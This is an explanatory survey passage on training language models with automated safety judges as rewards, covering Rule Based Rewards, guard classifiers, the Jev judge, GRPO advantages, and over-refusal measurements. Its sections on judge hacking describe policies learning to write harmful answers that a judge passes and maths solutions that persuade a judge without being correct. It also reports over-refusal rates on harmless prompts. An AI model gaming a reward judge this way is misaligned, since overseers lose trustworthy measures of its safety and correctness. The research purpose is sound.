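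The model can still earn a high reward when it refuses, because Yuan and colleagues count an answer as helpful if it explains the refusal well and offers safe alternatives. They compared this method with training on refusals in two otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's users. The new method made answers more helpful. It also improved safety on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.

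Another solution is to use different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a harm classifier's score for harmful prompts and a general preference model's score for harmless ones. This gave a better balance between safety and refusals than using the preference model for both. But somebody has to sort the training prompts correctly, because the model would again be rewarded for refusing a harmless prompt if it were put in the harmful group. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also mix in harmless prompts to keep their model from refusing everything, and report that safety training still often causes over-refusal.

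Over-refusal is easier to measure than many other side effects of a classifier, because researchers can ask harmless questions and count the refusals. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested chat models with XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones. One safe prompt asks how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% of the safe prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.4%. Some models had considerably different rates on another benchmark, so a low rate on one test does not rule out over-refusal on other prompts.

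Two automated judges in that study agreed almost perfectly about which models refused too much (a correlation of 0.99), but much less about which ones gave harmful answers (0.36). A developer can thus measure excessive refusal more reliably than harmful answers.

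## Automated safety judges as rewards in 2026

People labeled the training data for Sparrow's rule classifier and the cost model in Safe RLHF. Developers now often use language models instead, either to label a safety classifier's training data or to score a policy's answers directly during training.

### OpenAI's case against human safety labels

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why its OpenAI team wanted to rely less on human safety labels. The labels are expensive, and a developer who changes the safety policy may have to collect them again. Annotators also fill gaps in their instructions with their own opinions. In one experiment, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

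In their method, a language model called the grader estimates the probability that each of several simple statements about an answer is true, for example that it contains a short apology, criticises the user or complies with the request. The researchers wrote rules about which combinations of these features are best for each kind of request. Under these rules, a request for criminal advice should get a brief apology and a refusal without a lecture. Someone who asks about methods of self-harm should get a more sympathetic refusal, and a harmless request should get an answer.

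The reward for an answer y is

R(y) = R_help(y) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(y),

where R_help is the score of a preference model trained only on people's judgments of helpfulness. The φᵢ are the grader's probabilities and some combinations of them, and the weights wᵢ set how much each one counts.

To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers to each prompt. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. For every pair in which answer a should rank above answer b, they minimised

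max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a)),

which is zero once a leads by at least one point. If a good refusal scores 2.0 and a preachy one 1.6, the loss is 0.6. There are only about 20 weights for each kind of request, so finding them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. After a policy change, developers can rewrite the rules and refit the weights without collecting thousands of new human labels.

The researchers refined the grader's prompts using only 518 human-labelled answers. Sparrow, which also relied on rules, had needed more than 14,000 human-labelled conversations. The grader has to be a capable model, though, since the largest one judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 44%.

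### The comparison with human labels

For a baseline, annotators with months of experience in similar work rated four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The researchers trained a preference model on these ratings and their helpfulness data. They then judged the trained policies' answers themselves, without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Source of safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
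|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. It weights them equally, so it ranks the policy trained on human labels below one with no safety training. But that policy was also the only one that wrote nothing unsafe. It also did best on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where an automated check found no forbidden content in 99.8% of its answers, compared with 96.0% for Rule Based Rewards and 69.3% without safety training. A developer who considers a harmful answer much worse than a needless refusal might well prefer the human labels.

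The choice of examples explains at least part of the over-refusal. In a first attempt, the policy trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the test. The annotators' instructions called for varied answers but did not specify how often to include refusals that deserved a low rating, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers added bad refusals and used the corrected data for the baseline in the table. The policy would have learned to refuse even if every label had been correct, just as correctly labelled Wikipedia comments can teach a classifier that "gay" is a sign of toxicity.

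The Rule Based Rewards experiment is weak evidence that language models recognise harm better than people do, because the method penalised refusals of harmless requests directly, while the human data at first contained too few examples of them. The evaluators also belonged to the research team, so they could tell whether an answer followed the policy but were less likely to notice faults in the policy.

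Mu and colleagues warn that their method reduces human supervision and may magnify the grader's biases. They recommend measuring those biases and suggest that combining the method with human data could help.

### Who labelled the judges' training data

Guard classifiers are language models trained to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Many of their training labels come from other language models.

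- WildGuard is an open classifier from the Allen Institute for AI. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, had GPT-4 label most of the answers in its training data, while OpenAI's moderation service labelled requests from real conversations. When people checked 500 examples, they agreed with 92% of GPT-4's labels for harmful requests and 95% of those for refusals, but with only 82% of those for harmful answers, which matter most for a reward.
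- Qwen3Guard learned from 1.19 million examples. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, some had human labels, and several Qwen models voted on the rest. One of these models was a version of Qwen3-235B, which later served as a judge in the experiment with Qwen3Guard as the reward. That judge was therefore not fully independent.
- Llama Guard comes from Meta. Rao and colleagues list the training data of its first two versions as unavailable.

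Even less is known about Jev, a commercial judge that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no, and writes no text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reports that TypeSafe has not published Jev's training data, architecture or training reward, so outsiders cannot tell whose judgments Jev learned from.

### Jev's probability as a reward

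*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used Jev to train two open assistants, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The reward for an answer to a harmful prompt was 1 minus Jev's estimate of the probability that the answer would meaningfully help someone cause harm. For other prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability that the answer was a refusal.

The researchers trained both policies with GRPO, the method that Demir and colleagues had used to study bias. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, eight in this case, and each answer's advantage is

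Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group mean takes the place of PPO's value function, so there is no second network to train. Training then uses these advantages in the same way as PPO.

If seven answers have a reward of 1 and the eighth has 0, the seven get an advantage of 0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. If all eight have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy gets no signal from that prompt.

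Scoring the 76,800 answers in a full training run cost about two dollars. Having ten crowdworkers rate each answer would have required 768,000 human judgments.

### The share and the amount of missed harm

Jev estimates the probability p that an answer is harmful, and its confidence in the verdict is the larger of p and 1 − p. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as confident if this was at least 0.93. An answer with p = 0.30 has a confidence of only 0.70, so a developer could send it to a stronger judge. A harmful answer with p = 0.04 would pass with a confidence of 0.96 and would not be sent to a second judge.

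Before training, the researchers tested Jev on answers that people had labelled for WildGuard's test set. It confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers, or 11.2%, but never confidently flagged a harmless one. A policy could therefore exploit Jev by writing more of the kinds of harmful answers it passes.

To find out whether this happened, the researchers had Qwen3Guard label every answer written during training. These labels did not affect the reward. The researchers then calculated two measures for the harmful prompts:

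- the share, which is the percentage of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed;
- the amount, which is the number of those passed answers as a percentage of all answers, harmful or not.

The two are related by

amount = share × proportion of answers that are harmful.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and Jev confidently passes 15 of them. The share is 15% of harmful answers, and the amount is 1.5% of all answers. If training leaves only 30 harmful answers and Jev confidently passes 6, the share rises to 20% but the amount falls to 0.6%. The share also rises if training removes only the harm that Jev detects. A rising share is therefore not enough to show that the policy is exploiting the judge, though a rising amount is much stronger evidence.

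The researchers compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299. The amount of harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs that used its probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. Missed harm as a share of all harm rose in 37 of 44 comparisons, which covered the 11 runs under four ways of deciding which answers were harmful. Training thus reduced both the harm that Jev detects and the harm it misses, but it reduced the detected harm faster.

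### Cutting the probability to 0 or 1

In two more runs with Llama, Lee and colleagues gave an answer a reward of 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The judge and its question stayed the same, but missed harm now rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The table compares these runs with the two that used the full probability under the same settings.

| Reward for Llama | Answers that are harmful | Share passed | Amount passed |
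|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| 0 or 1, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| 0 or 1, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

The share rose by almost the same amount in the second run with each type of reward, but the reduction in total harm differed more. When the reward was a probability, total harm fell by about 70% in both runs, which more than offset the rising share. When the reward was 0 or 1, total harm fell by 4% and 36%, which was not enough to offset it.

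HarmBench, a standard benchmark, would not have revealed the problem. It measures how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed set of requests, and training with the yes-or-no reward lowered that rate from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%. The problem was only slightly visible on another benchmark, StrongREJECT, where the harm score rose from 0.018 to 0.021 and 0.022.

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to sparse signals. With the yes-or-no reward, all eight rewards were equal in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, so these groups contributed nothing to training. With the probability as the reward, that share was 70–75%. It may have stayed this high partly because Jev's probabilities have only two decimals, as Tang and Zheng report, so eight clear refusals can easily get the same score.

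*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* gives a formula for this effect. If each answer is safe with probability q, a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe answers with probability

1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸.

If a policy gives a safe answer with probability q, a group of eight answers has a 99% chance of including both safe and unsafe ones at q = 0.5, but only a 7.7% chance at q = 0.99 or q = 0.01. A policy that almost always gives an unsafe answer therefore learns as little as one that almost never does. In an experiment with yes-or-no safety rewards, half of the groups were entirely unsafe and gave the policy no direction for improvement.

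Lee and colleagues add that the signal was too large in the groups that had one, because their rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.41, compared with 0.06 for the probability. This part of the explanation is less convincing, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale before it can affect the policy.

That division may explain why the probability worked better. Suppose a group contains seven clear refusals with p = 0.01 and one harmful answer that Jev passes with p = 0.05. The yes-or-no reward is 1 for all eight, which gives the policy nothing to learn from. The probability reward is 0.99 for the refusals and 0.95 for the harmful answer, and after the division the harmful answer gets an advantage of −2.65, as if Jev had clearly flagged it. Training can therefore discourage an answer that the judge passes, provided that the judge scores refusals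 slightly higher. But the division also turns small random differences between harmless answers into full-sized signals.

### When the probability was not enough

Lee and colleagues also trained Llama with WildGuard's probability as the reward. The rate of missed harm stayed at about 0.2% as judged by Qwen3Guard. As judged by gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other, though only the first increase was significant. No human checked these runs. If gpt-oss-120b's judgments are correct, a probability reward can still lead to exploitation, and Qwen3Guard alone would not have detected it.

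Mathematics experiments give clearer evidence because the right answers are known. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward was a language model's estimate of the probability that a solution was correct. A judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 57% of the smaller trained model's answers to new problems at first and 91% later, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With the smallest judge, at 1 billion parameters, acceptance reached 100% and only 2% of the answers were correct.

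More accurate judges were harder to exploit. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the share of the policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 47% to 58%, while the share that were correct stayed at 33%. The policy had still learned to write more convincing answers without solving more problems. In one example from a larger policy, the judge accepted a fluent solution in which every step was right except the final sum.

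When Wang rewarded actual correctness, the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by 5.4 percentage points, so GRPO alone does not explain the failure. The smaller policy did not improve detectably even with this reward, which means the judge is not the only reason its accuracy failed to rise.

Safety training has one advantage over mathematics training: the policy can already refuse, and refusing is an honest way to satisfy a harm judge. Satisfying a mathematics judge honestly requires solving the problem. This may be why using Jev's probability as the reward reduced harm, while the mathematics judges mostly rewarded persuasion.

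### Errors that different judges share

A second judge can correct only the errors it does not share with the first. Of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed before training, WildGuard also confidently passed 16, and Llama Guard 3 passed 15. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected counts would have been about four for WildGuard and about three for Llama Guard 3.

The pattern also appears outside safety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive language-model judges on 5,003 judgments of texts such as essays and chatbot replies. When Jev was confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the human label, so mistakes in the labels would also appear as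 shared errors.

The language-model judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev. Sending only Jev's uncertain cases to one of them saved most of that cost, but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The researchers achieved that gain only by using the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold.

Lee and colleagues tried the same arrangement during training, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the second judge. In a human-labelled sample of Jev's uncertain cases, GPT-4o-mini caught 7 of 9 harmful answers but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. The trained Llama models refused more harmless requests without becoming clearly safer. GPT-4o-mini matched Jev's verdict on about 98% of the answers that Jev confidently passed or flagged, so sending it those too would have changed little.

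### What two annotators found

Two annotators labelled 200 answers from the end of two Llama runs that used the probability reward. These included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. According to the final human labels, only 13.3% of the 60 were harmful (95% interval 5% to 23%). Lee and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard and similar reference judges overstate the harm Jev misses by a factor of seven to nine.

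The two annotators agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.21, and when they disagreed, one designated annotator's label was used. The figure would have been 33.3% if a harmful label from either annotator had been enough, and zero if both had been required.

This also limits what the audit can show about shared errors. Of the answers that Jev had confidently passed, the final labels marked ten as harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, the same one. But none of the ten was labeled harmful by both annotators, so these may be borderline cases more than clear mistakes by the judges. The earlier test on WildGuard's data is better evidence because each label came from a majority of three annotators, though their agreement on harmful answers was also only moderate, with a kappa of 0.50.

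The annotators saw only answers from the last 50 steps, so their labels cannot confirm that missed harm fell during training. They also labeled no answers from the runs with the yes-or-no reward. If Qwen3Guard overstated missed harm in those runs by the same factor, the increases of 1.5 and 1.7 points would be about 0.2 points. That missed harm increased is more certain than the size of the increase, since gpt-oss's labels also showed an increase in both runs.

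### The cost in helpfulness

Both assistants became less useful when Jev's probability was the only reward. For ordinary prompts, the reward depended only on whether the assistant refused, so a curt answer earned as much as a good one. On a set of general instructions, the average length of Llama's answers fell from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other.

The remedy was to have Jev also rate the helpfulness of answers to harmless prompts from 0 to 4. The reward for these prompts became

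h/4 − p_refusal,

where h is the expected rating and p_refusal is the probability that the answer is a refusal. A perfect answer earns 1 and a useless refusal earns −1. The table gives the results of both runs at the end of training. The win rate is how often gpt-oss preferred the trained model's answers to the original's, and the last column is for harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model and reward | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Win rate on general instructions | Harmless requests refused |
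|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 28.7% | 50% | 28.7% |
| Llama, probability | 4.0% / 15.3% | 22.7% / 34.1% | 25.6% / 15.7% |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7% / 3.3% | 59.4% / 53.2% | 42.8% / 22.9% |
| Qwen before training | 24.0% | 50% | 17.9% |
| Qwen, probability | 5.3% / 4.7% | 16.8% / 19.7% | 47.8% / 76.9% |
| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7% / 11.7% | 44.1% / 46.5% | 70.2% / 26.6% |

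The helpfulness rating made Llama safer and more useful than before training. Qwen recovered most of its lost helpfulness but remained slightly less helpful than the original model. The rating did not solve over-refusal. Qwen refused 70.2% of the harmless requests in one run and 26.6% in the other, both more than before training.

These large differences between runs make the comparisons less certain. Each of the main conditions had only two runs, and results also varied within a run. In the second Llama run with the probability reward, the HarmBench rate was 1.3% after 200 steps and 15.3% after 300. The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using a single algorithm. They relied mostly on one judge and tried the yes-or-no reward only on Llama. The advice to keep the full probability is easy to follow and fits the way GRPO works, but the evidence comes from a small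 experiment.

### What people would still have to label

An automated judge can score every answer in these training runs, which crowdworkers could not realistically have done, and its question and threshold can stay the same throughout. Human labels are still needed to test the judge, and a test set stays useful for much longer than training labels. When TypeSafe released a new version of Jev, Lee and colleagues reran their offline tests on it for 14 cents. The new version had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one.

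Such a test cannot detect a policy that learns to write answers unlike those in the test set, so people must also label answers from the training run itself. This becomes harder as the policy improves. If Qwen3Guard's figures for the first Llama run are about 7.5 times too high, the true rate of missed harm fell from about 0.20% to 0.07%. Confirming that fall with random samples would take roughly 6,600 human-labelled answers from each period. Labelling mainly the answers on which automated judges disagree requires far fewer labels, but it misses harm that none of the judges flag.

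More labels would not resolve the annotators' disagreement. With a kappa of 0.21, the measured harm depends heavily on whether one harmful label is enough to count an output as harmful. A developer has to choose that rule before using the human labels to check the judge.
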